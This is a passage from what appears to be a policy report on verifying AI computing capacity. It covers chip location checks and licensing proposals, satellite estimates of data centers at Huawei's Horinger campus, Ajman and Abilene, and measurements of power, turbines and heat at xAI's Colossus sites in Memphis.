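The scheme also excludes chips from makers that don't take part. Huawei has no reason to make its Ascend chips respond to an American landmark server, and a US law can't force it to. A new requirement also wouldn't reveal the location of the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably already moved into China, unless the owners installed the new firmware and connected the chips.

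Avellar suggests that export controls could test methods for future AI agreements. An agreement that included China would need different institutions, because CSET's design gives a US agency the central role. It would also need a way to trust chipmakers, because a manufacturer that kept copies of its chips' private keys could answer location checks for any of them from anywhere. The United States would therefore want assurance about how Huawei creates its keys, and China would want the same assurance about Nvidia.

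Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip or what it computes. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese companies have access to more than twice as much computing power through data centers abroad as through smuggled chips. The chips in those data centers could pass every location check. Nvidia says it is applying new US remote-access rules worldwide, but a cloud company can follow the rules only if it knows who its customers are.

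### Chips that report or limit their own use

Some proposals would have chips report what they are doing as well as where they are. Fleet Intelligence already shows how busy each GPU is, but that doesn't distinguish training from inference, since both can keep a chip busy. To reveal a forbidden training run, a chip would have to record something about the computation and sign the record so that the chip's owner couldn't alter it. The signed measurements in Fleet Intelligence cover the chip's firmware and configuration, not its workload.

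Other proposals would have the chip itself enforce a limit. For example, it might run at full speed only with a signed licence that expired every month, which the verifier would renew only if the chip responded from an approved location. This would address the problem of chips that stop responding, because they would slow down once their licences expired.

Nvidia opposes any function that would let an outsider disable its chips. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Anyone who stole the licensing key or blocked renewals could shut down many data centers at once. The Fleet Intelligence agent can't be used to shut down chips because it only reads data.

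Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* states that methods of restricting where a chip can be used are mature. That claim is about chips in general and doesn't show that a lock on an AI chip would withstand attack by a government that had the chip in its own laboratory. A buyer would also have to accept that another country could switch off its data centers. This may be a greater obstacle to an international agreement than the engineering, and it is one reason to consider using measuring equipment outside the chip that both sides could inspect.

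## Data center construction at Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's Ascend chips will probably never respond to an American location check, but the buildings that house them are visible from space. The Horinger campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest groups of these buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The images show roughly how much heat the buildings can remove, and the paper infers the chips from other evidence.

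### From cooling equipment to megawatts

The campus was easy to find. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, according to *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's data center database. Builders demolished villages to make room for the West, South and North zones. All three contain almost identical three-storey buildings, so their size and shape don't show which ones are for AI.

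An image from August 18, 2026 shows many cooling towers and air-cooled chillers on the roofs of two buildings in the South zone. In the North zone, one of two buildings has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and the other has no visible cooling equipment. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so builders were probably no longer adding to it. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and therefore need more cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and excluded it, which left four apparently complete buildings, two in the South zone and two in the West.

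Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. At Horinger, the amount of cooling plausibly distinguished the campus from some other kinds of data center, but it would not distinguish an AI data center from another power-hungry one, such as a conventional supercomputer.

The next step is to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Counting the fans on each unit usually requires images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or better. Two formulas then convert cooling into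 power:

*IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness is the ratio of total power to IT power, normally 1.2 or 1.4.

The first part worked well for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their combined capacity is 210.5 megawatts according to the model. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. That is less than 1 percent above the model's figure.

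For the four buildings at Horinger, the model gives a total of 286 megawatts of IT power.

### How far the cooling model can be wrong

Omaha is one of two sites whose true cooling capacity Epoch AI has obtained, and the model was nearly exact for both. In other cases, Epoch AI could compare its result only with another estimate, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of those estimates.

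The model's record is better than the product specifications would suggest. The same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it, and its true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the prediction. But Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data, and the model's largest error was greater before the tuning. A model usually performs better on the data used to tune it than on new cases, so the range of 77 to 118 percent probably overstates its accuracy. The factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives for 80 percent of its estimates is a safer guide, and would put Horinger's capacity between about 204 and 400 megawatts.

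Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first treated the units as evaporative cooling towers and calculated a figure of 1.5 gigawatts. It later learned that they were air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to notice because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same confusion might have gone unnoticed if it had inflated a small building's figure from 40 to 100 megawatts.

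Some data centers, such as Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling fans outside to count. Amazon's design can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, but Epoch AI's model doesn't cover it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power, but an owner who wanted to avoid attention might accept a less efficient building.

Estimates also depend on knowing local engineering practice. In *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) describe their tour of Galaxy, a campus in the city of Ulanqab planned for up to 800 megawatts. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, and it has no central chiller plant, a design they describe as common in Inner Mongolia. An analyst who expected to find large chillers there could underestimate the site.

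These errors all occurred at sites whose owners had no particular reason to mislead anyone. A state trying to evade an agreement could put cooling equipment indoors, or install extra towers on ordinary buildings so that its AI data centers stood out less. The factor of 1.4 therefore does not measure how the model would perform against deliberate deception.

### Which buildings are running

Cottier and Bye first checked that each building looked complete from the outside, with cooling, backup generators and car parks in place and no construction under way. Because a finished building may still be empty, they then looked for signs that the cooling was working.

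Signs that a cooling tower is operating include a plume of condensed water vapour above it and coloured "ghosts" around its fans. The ghosts appear because satellite cameras can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade shows up in a different place in each colour. The table shows how Epoch AI applied this evidence, and its last two columns show how much each building added to the site's running total.

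| Building | Zone | Main evidence | Counted from | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | Complete exterior, moving fans, later water vapour | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | Complete exterior, moving fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | Complete exterior, moving fans | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | Local government notice of completion | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | 23,000 |

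The dates for both buildings are approximate. Building 1 was structurally complete in an image from February 24, 2025, and its fans were moving in an image from June 11, so it could have started operating at any time in between. For Building 2, a local government announcement reported a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026, and Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers.

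Moving fans don't prove that a building is full, because engineers may run the cooling during tests or for the first few rows of servers. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes colour traces on a small number of fans at a Meta site in Alabama, but counts no operating capacity there because construction was still going on. At a Meta site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats traces on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were in use. The cars add only a little to this evidence because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, vehicles show only that staff are probably on site.

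Visible water vapour suggests that a building's cooling towers are running, but a working tower may produce no visible plume in warm or dry air. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw vapour over Building 1 but none over Building 4, which also had a crane above it, and concluded that Building 4 wasn't yet running at full capacity. The crane was probably better evidence for this than the lack of vapour.

The four buildings in the table total 216 megawatts, below their full capacity of 286, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. The images can't confirm this share, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average. If the three working buildings were completely full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents rather than 81,000.

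### From megawatts to chips

Cottier and Bye put the IT power of the three working buildings at about 170 megawatts, but they had no images of the chips inside. To work out what the racks contained, they used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed that each chip went into service four months after its sale. Building 1 opened early enough to have received a mixture of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs, while the later buildings would have received only 910Cs. They estimated that the three buildings held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in total.

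The published total of 81,000 H100-equivalents roughly follows from these numbers. The estimate uses 0.76 H100-equivalents per 910C, so 105,000 of them come to 79,800. If a 910B, which has one compute die instead of two, is worth half as much, the 8,000 910Bs add about 3,000. The sum is 2 percent above the published total, a trivial difference given the interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The choice of chip matters much more. With Nvidia's GB200 systems, the same 170 megawatts could support about 206,000 H100-equivalents, and nothing in the images rules that out. The other evidence about the chips at Horinger is strong, because Huawei owns them and reports in its documents that the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large models. The four-month delay is less certain. If Huawei installed its chips sooner, some of the chips in Building 5 could be newer Ascend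 950s.

Another campus in Inner Mongolia, built by the data center company VNET, is harder to assess. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its IT power at 221 megawatts and its computing capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses 910Cs. If the racks held GB200 systems instead, the capacity would be about 268,000 H100-equivalents. It names ByteDance as the chips' owner and user but marks both as speculative. The dates are also less certain than Horinger's, because Epoch AI assumes that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete. Epoch AI's estimates give Ulanqab about 15 percent more computing capacity per megawatt than Horinger's Building 5, even with the same chip at both sites.

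As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the 105,000 910Cs at Horinger with the estimated 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The campus would have used about 11 percent of them, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China. But the chip types came from the same sales estimates, so the check could rule out an impossible total and still miss a moderate error. If Huawei had sold a third fewer 910Cs than Epoch AI thinks, Horinger's share would be about 17 percent, which is also plausible.

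Horinger trails the leading American sites even after allowing for this uncertainty. Cottier and Bye calculate that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Even at the top of its interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The width of the interval is a bigger problem for checking a declaration. Huawei could declare 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger and install 120,000, and the images would still be consistent with the declaration.

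Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for this purpose because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can't show the chips but can independently verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The reply's author had also contributed to Epoch AI's database. The Horinger estimate largely supports both positions, because the images gave a useful figure for the buildings' capacity but the number and type of chips came from other sources.

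The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show how the builder plans to arrange the rows of racks. An observer would need a clear image from the right few weeks, and would still not know which chips went into the racks.

### Checking a company's announcements at Ajman

Satellite images are most useful when there is a specific claim to test. In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with images of the site.

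In its first statement, on October 15, 2024, Khazna accurately said that it had broken ground. A free, low-resolution image from the day before shows the outline of the site and freshly disturbed earth.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the building's steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations were still unfinished. That image alone doesn't rule out very rapid construction over the next 18 days, but later images show that in August metal supports covered much of the building and the eastern end still had none. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the visible frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

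Khazna first said that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then that an initial phase would be finished in December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an observer had reason to doubt the first date even without images. The images showed how far construction was behind that date.

This kind of check would also work well for verifying an agreement that limited construction. If a country declared that it had stopped building at a site, an inspector could compare images taken a few months apart to see whether the roof had expanded. Images would need to be taken at short intervals in China, where builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). Cloudy regions would be harder to monitor.

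### Using permits and company statements at Abilene

More documents are available for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, than for Horinger. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the eight-building campus, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI had six sources for the campus's power capacity, some of them direct reports and others based on its cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

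Company statements support a figure in that range. Crusoe had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, or 144 megawatts in total at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle executive told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, which is also 103 megawatts per building. The match is reassuring, but Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project and may both have been quoting the same design figure.

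An air-quality permit application included blueprints of the first two buildings. A Texas regulatory filing gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for four data halls, and Epoch AI used that date for Building 2. The building looked unfinished in images from September and complete by mid-January, which is consistent with the filing.

Filings are less reliable about the future. Buildings 3 and 4 were due in March 2026. They looked complete on March 24, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. Oracle said in April that only 200 megawatts was operational at the site. Epoch AI estimated that both buildings had started operating by May 23, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a Crusoe press release indicating that they were still offline in June. If so, Epoch AI counted about 254,000 H100-equivalents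 too early, which is three times its estimate for everything running at Horinger. The error would have lasted a few months at most, because Oracle had delivered the buildings by September.

Even well-documented plans can change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to use an adjacent 900-megawatt site. Satellite images would have shown construction continuing next door, but not that the customer had changed.

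Analysts have much less of this evidence at Horinger. The main public documents are Huawei's descriptions, the notice about Building 2 and a report that the next building can hold 100,000 AI chips. Epoch AI expects that building to start in February 2028, based on how long earlier ones took. According to another report, the campus could grow to up to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI hasn't been able to confirm this.

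### Finding sites that nobody has announced

Horinger, Ajman and Abilene were all publicly known before anyone studied them in satellite images. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from an announcement, a news article, a commercial database or social media, and then looks for it in images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

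Searching without any such lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to it, because data center buildings can look too generic and vary between companies and countries. It is also expensive for outsiders. Commercial images start at around $15 per square kilometre, and Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometres, so photographing the region once would cost at least $18 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites could show where builders had cleared land, and an analyst could then buy detailed pictures of only those places. Governments with their own satellites have fewer constraints, but they would still have to recognise data centers in the images, and automated recognition remains largely an idea.

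Epoch AI's database gives some indication of how much a determined public search can find. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, in November 2025 it covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered. By December 3, 2026, the estimate was 46 percent of deployed capacity, from 99 data centers. Some of the increase came from growth at sites Epoch AI was already watching, but the increase also suggests that much of the missing capacity could have been found earlier.

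That figure is uncertain, partly because the world total comes from estimates of chip sales, so from about 20 to 70 percent of capacity could be at sites that Epoch AI doesn't list. Most of the unlisted capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity.

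Sites of that size are large by the standards of a strict agreement. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 21 megawatts of IT power, but with GB200 systems it needs only about 8. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of this size are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. This is more plausible for a building an analyst has already singled out than for one among thousands. Epoch AI's experience suggests that knowing where to look is the harder task at this size.

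*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more optimistic, arguing that the power lines large data centers need are easy to see in satellite images and that inspectors could then visit any site with unusually high power use. Power lines would be most useful for finding the largest sites, since a 20-megawatt cluster could share a connection with a factory.

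China is the hardest large country to survey from public sources. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counted only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in one development zone in Ulanqab.

Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. They say this is because ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the capacity, and several large landlords don't publish filings, and because most primary sources are in Chinese. The estimates may also differ in what they count, such as planned buildings or empty halls. Everlyn and colleagues counted building by building and found more than 24 gigawatts in over 1,000 data centers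 of every kind, but they sell the underlying data, so outsiders can't readily check the total.

By that count, the average Chinese data center has roughly 24 megawatts. If all of that were IT power and a tenant filled the building with Ascends, it would hold about 11,000 H100-equivalents. Everlyn and colleagues also report high vacancy rates. A state that wanted a hidden cluster might therefore be able to put the chips in a half-empty, already mapped data center instead of building a new one. The most visible change would be additional cooling, and an observer would need recent, detailed images of hundreds of ordinary roofs to notice it.

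Data centers hidden underground or under water are harder to assess. Scher and Thiergart suggest using geophysical sensors to detect the construction of underground data centers. Some researchers have proposed that a state could put data centers under water. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, writes that it is unclear whether these would be feasible at the scale of frontier training and notes a lack of serious research into whether they could be detected. A state may have little reason to build either kind, because ordinary buildings have so much empty space.

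## Power draw at the Colossus data center in Memphis

The cooling equipment on a data center's roof shows roughly how much power the building could use, but not how much it is using. Outsiders have tried to establish both at Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, set up in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. They had more evidence than at most sites because the city's utility published supply figures, Musk disclosed the number of chips, and environmental lawyers arranged flights over the site with ordinary and thermal cameras.

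### The turbines outside the building

xAI's chips were ready before its grid connection. Fortune (2025) reported in January of that year that xAI was running temporary generators because the utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), could not yet deliver the first 150 megawatts it had requested. The site had been operating for months by then. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates its IT power at 139 megawatts in September 2024 and 278 megawatts in February 2025. A site map from MLGW (2024) gave the existing substation 8 megawatts of immediate capacity and 50 megawatts from August. An observer who relied on grid records alone would have missed most of the site's power.

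The rest came from gas turbines. *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, counts 35 turbines in photographs taken from an aeroplane. It puts their combined capacity at 422 megawatts, almost as much as a public gas power plant elsewhere in Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images would also have been good enough to count them.

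The Federation of American Scientists calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of permits for 15 that xAI was offered in 2024. Local records don't support that date. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the Shelby County Health Department found no permits for the site in August 2024. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county approved it on July 2. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* also dates the permit to July, and Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that none of the turbines had a permit before then. In April 2025, therefore, xAI had applied to permit 15 turbines but had no permits yet.

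The photographs had settled how many turbines there were but not whether they were legal, and the two sides also disagreed about whether xAI needed a permit at all. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days, while a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center said no such exemption existed for turbines (Fortune, 2025). The health department accepted xAI's argument that the machines were temporary, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. A local board dismissed the law center's appeal as moot in December 2025. A month later, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits.

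Ordinary photographs could not show how many of the 35 turbines were running. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were. The Southern Environmental Law Center then commissioned a second flight, this time with a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. The images showed more than 30 turbines in operation.

The image is strong evidence about the moment of the flight, but it doesn't show how many turbines were running when the mayor spoke, or how much power each one was generating. With an average capacity of about 12 megawatts, 30 turbines would generate about 360 megawatts at full output and 180 at half output, and the image might look much the same in both cases.

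After the legal threats, xAI removed the turbines that the permit didn't cover. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in an image from October 2025, within the permit's limit of 15.

### Three routes to 300 megawatts

The Federation of American Scientists compared evidence about the site's total power from its substations, its cooling equipment and the published figure of 300 megawatts.

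Satellite images showed three substations, recognisable by their steel frames and transformers. The *2025 xAI Update* (2025) from MLGW, the local utility, lists 8 megawatts from the first, which already existed, and 142 from the second, which was new. The third looked about as large as the second, which suggested that it could also provide about 150 megawatts. That agreed with MLGW's statement that xAI had requested another 150.

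Size was a good guide here because the same utility was connecting both substations for the same customer, but it is less reliable for estimating how much power a substation delivers. In 2025 xAI was receiving only 8 megawatts from the older substation, although MLGW's 2024 map showed 50 megawatts of capacity there.

The estimate based on the cooling equipment ranges from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this only weakly confirms the figure. The published figure is also probably the sum of xAI's two requests to the utility, in which case it isn't a separate measurement.

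The number of chips is a better check. xAI had installed about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025 and added 30,000 chips in GB200 systems that summer. Epoch AI estimates that they need 340 megawatts of IT power. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, gave the site's capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. These figures depend on company statements, but they come from two companies.

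At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4 between total power and IT power, Colossus's 340 megawatts of IT power would require 476 megawatts in all, 176 more than the 300 from the grid. Fifteen turbines of average size would add about 180 megawatts, enough to cover the shortfall. But the permitted turbines may not be of average size, the site may need less cooling than the ratio implies, and chips rarely all run at their rated maximum. Without meter readings, an outsider can't tell whether the turbines run every day or only serve as a backup.

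The dates are uncertain too. Epoch AI counted the third substation as supplying the building from November 2025, because the utility had expected to connect it that fall. Satellite images show it still under construction in October and connected by February 11, 2026, but they can't show whether xAI had permission to use the added capacity. WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, authorised up to 150 more megawatts for xAI in February. If that authorisation was for Colossus 1, Epoch AI's date was about three months early.

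### Capacity, momentary draw and energy

None of these methods measured how much electricity Colossus used. Capacity, in megawatts, is the most power that a piece of equipment can carry, generate or remove as heat. Draw, also in megawatts, is the power a site takes at a given moment. Energy, in megawatt-hours, is the draw added up over time. Two data centers with identical substations and cooling towers can use different amounts of energy. One that draws 300 megawatts all day uses 7,200 megawatt-hours, while one that draws 300 for half the day and 100 for the other half uses 4,800.

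| Evidence at Colossus 1 | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two main substations | About 150 MW each | Capacity of the grid supply |
| Cooling equipment | Roughly 200 to 500 MW | Capacity to remove heat |
| Turbines in aerial photographs, April 2025 | 35 turbines, 422 MW | Capacity to generate power on site |
| Turbines in thermal images, April 2025 | More than 30 running | Which machines were on at one moment |
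| Reported number of chips | 340 MW of IT power | Highest expected draw of the computing equipment |
| Electricity and gas meters | Held by the utility | Draw and energy |

A data center's capacity can change while its computers stay the same. By September 2025, xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 but hadn't finished installing the cooling towers that would replace them. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts, then raised it again in November. The chips may have run slower in between, or the remaining cooling equipment may have been enough in the cooler weather.

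Of the three quantities, energy is the closest measure of how much computation a site has performed. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an observer who could measure all the energy reaching a data center could estimate the number of operations from it. They expect the estimate to be coarse and perhaps useful only for detecting large violations. A meter doesn't show which chips used the energy or how efficiently the software ran on them.

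### What the utilities know

MLGW has the best information about the site's grid power because it runs the connection. TVA's board must approve any load above 100 megawatts, according to the Memphis Flyer, so the public could learn of xAI's first 150 megawatts before the new substation was finished. MLGW must also study how a large new load would affect the grid before connecting it. These approvals and studies give advance notice of a big data center, though a developer could avoid the TVA board's review by requesting 100 megawatts or less.

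The utility's electricity meter doesn't count power from on-site turbines, so it gives a much less complete picture of a site that uses them. At Colossus 1, gas readings could fill the gap, because MLGW also sells gas and the factory draws it from a city main. A turbine converts perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity, so if the gas meter recorded 900 megawatt-hours of fuel, the turbines would have generated between 270 and 360 megawatt-hours. An inspector with both sets of readings could estimate the site's energy use fairly well, as long as no fuel arrived by truck.

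Batteries also make sudden drops in grid draw harder to interpret. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) describes 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries at the site for use during outages and periods of peak demand. xAI has agreed to reduce its use of grid power at such times, which MLGW says typically last two to four hours and happen only a few times a year. A sudden drop might therefore mean that the computers had stopped, or that they were running on batteries. The batteries have little effect on the site's total grid draw over a month, because they have to recharge. They are easy to see from above, and Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 battery units in a satellite image of xAI's Memphis hub.

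xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, has depended even more on its own generation. Its turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from the data center, so a search limited to Tennessee's records would have missed them. Counts of these turbines differ. Cleanview, a market research firm, reports that the groups suing xAI in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines, and that the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview found 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reports the same number from the regulator's emails. Some of the differences are probably real changes, since xAI was still adding turbines that spring. xAI's response to the lawsuit was that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

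The generating equipment at Colossus 2 gave a useful estimate of the site's power capacity. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the generation about 900. A company filing indicated about 830 megawatts for the GPU servers alone, which Epoch AI converts to 946 megawatts of IT power by adding networking and other equipment. The lowest of these three IT power figures is about 10 percent below the highest. Because all three are capacities, their agreement is weak evidence of how much power the site was drawing.

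Plans for the grid connection there are less certain. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that on November 29, 2026, Musk announced almost a gigawatt of additional power from TVA, though TVA itself had given no figure at the time.

Memphis is a favourable case because its utility is public and its residents can request records. In many countries, the government whose compliance is in question would also control the grid data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other states might obtain such data by espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. They note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to test the official figures. That method works for a whole economy, but a 20-megawatt data center would be too small to notice in a regional total. Even one the size of Colossus 1 would be hard to distinguish, because it shares its industrial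 park with a gas power plant and a steel mill.

Pollution measurements have the same weakness. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis. Turbines emit the gas, but so do traffic and other industry. The measurement might help confirm that a known site is burning fuel, but such a small rise would be of little use for finding an unknown site.

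### Heat seen from the air and from space

A thermal camera is one of the few ways to observe activity without the owner's help. Journalists repeated the law center's method at Southaven. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes thermal drone footage from late January 2026 that showed turbines running there without a permit. Epoch AI also uses thermal drone images to help determine when data centers start operating.

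A foreign government can refuse drones and light aircraft access to its airspace, but satellites don't need that access. The Federation of American Scientists expects that a thermal satellite could detect heat from a data hall's walls and roof, chillers, and substations. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, nearly 50 times the area of a pixel in the 50-centimetre images used to identify data centers. One of the 5.5-metre cooling fans on Google's building in Omaha would fill about two pixels. HotSat-2 could probably show that a row of cooling units was warm, but it would be much harder to tell which units were running.

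How often a satellite operator can take thermal images of a site depends on how many satellites it has, their orbits and the weather, because clouds block thermal infrared. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 provide free thermal images, but each passes over a given place only once every 16 days, and their thermal sensors have a resolution of 100 metres. Their images might show that a large industrial site was warm. Each image records a single moment, so a site that ran only between passes could look idle, but hiding this way would be expensive because billions of dollars' worth of chips would be unused for most of the day.

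Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from so many chips is hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists is more tentative and lists thermal images of working data centers as a subject for future research. Its caution seems justified for measuring power, because cooling towers work by evaporation and can release a great deal of energy without becoming very warm. Colossus 1 relied solely on cooling towers by February 2026. Sunlight also heats the roof, so night images are easier to interpret.

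Thermal satellites are therefore better suited to checking whether a known site is running than to estimating its power. If a building that was supposed to be closed is warmer at night than an empty warehouse, inspectors have a reason to visit.

### Whether power reveals the kind of work

Power measurements could in principle help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on parts of the same calculation. They compute for a short time, exchange their results, and wait for the slowest chip before starting the next step. They use more power while computing than while waiting, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls with each step. Meta has described swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models, when tens of thousands of chips paused or resumed at once.

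Power draw usually looks smoother during inference than during training. Requests from different users arrive independently, so some chips are busy while others wait. Total draw changes mainly over hours, as people wake up, work and go to bed.

Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarises a CNBC documentary that said the load at Colossus was damaging the data center's gas turbines. Rapid swings in load from training could cause such damage, so the report hints that they occur at Colossus, but it is second-hand and doesn't include a measurement of the load. Owen also presents the damage as the reason xAI gave up a plan to operate off-grid, which is hard to reconcile with MLGW's documents showing a grid connection in preparation from 2024.

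An observer would need several power readings per second to see the swings. Suppose a cluster like the first 100,000 chips at Colossus draws 139 megawatts for five seconds while computing, then half as much for one second while exchanging results. A billing meter that records one value every 15 minutes would show a steady draw of about 127 megawatts, the same as it would show for an inference service with that average.

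The reading also depends on where the meter is. The batteries at Colossus have a capacity of 150 megawatts, about twice the 70-megawatt swing in this example. With suitable controls, they could absorb the swing, and a meter on the grid side would show an almost constant draw. Recording the original pattern would require a sensor between the batteries and the servers, which needs the owner's consent. A sensor elsewhere on the local grid might detect large swings as small changes in voltage without anyone entering the site. In Memphis, it could also pick up the steel mill, because mills that melt scrap with electricity also produce rapid swings.

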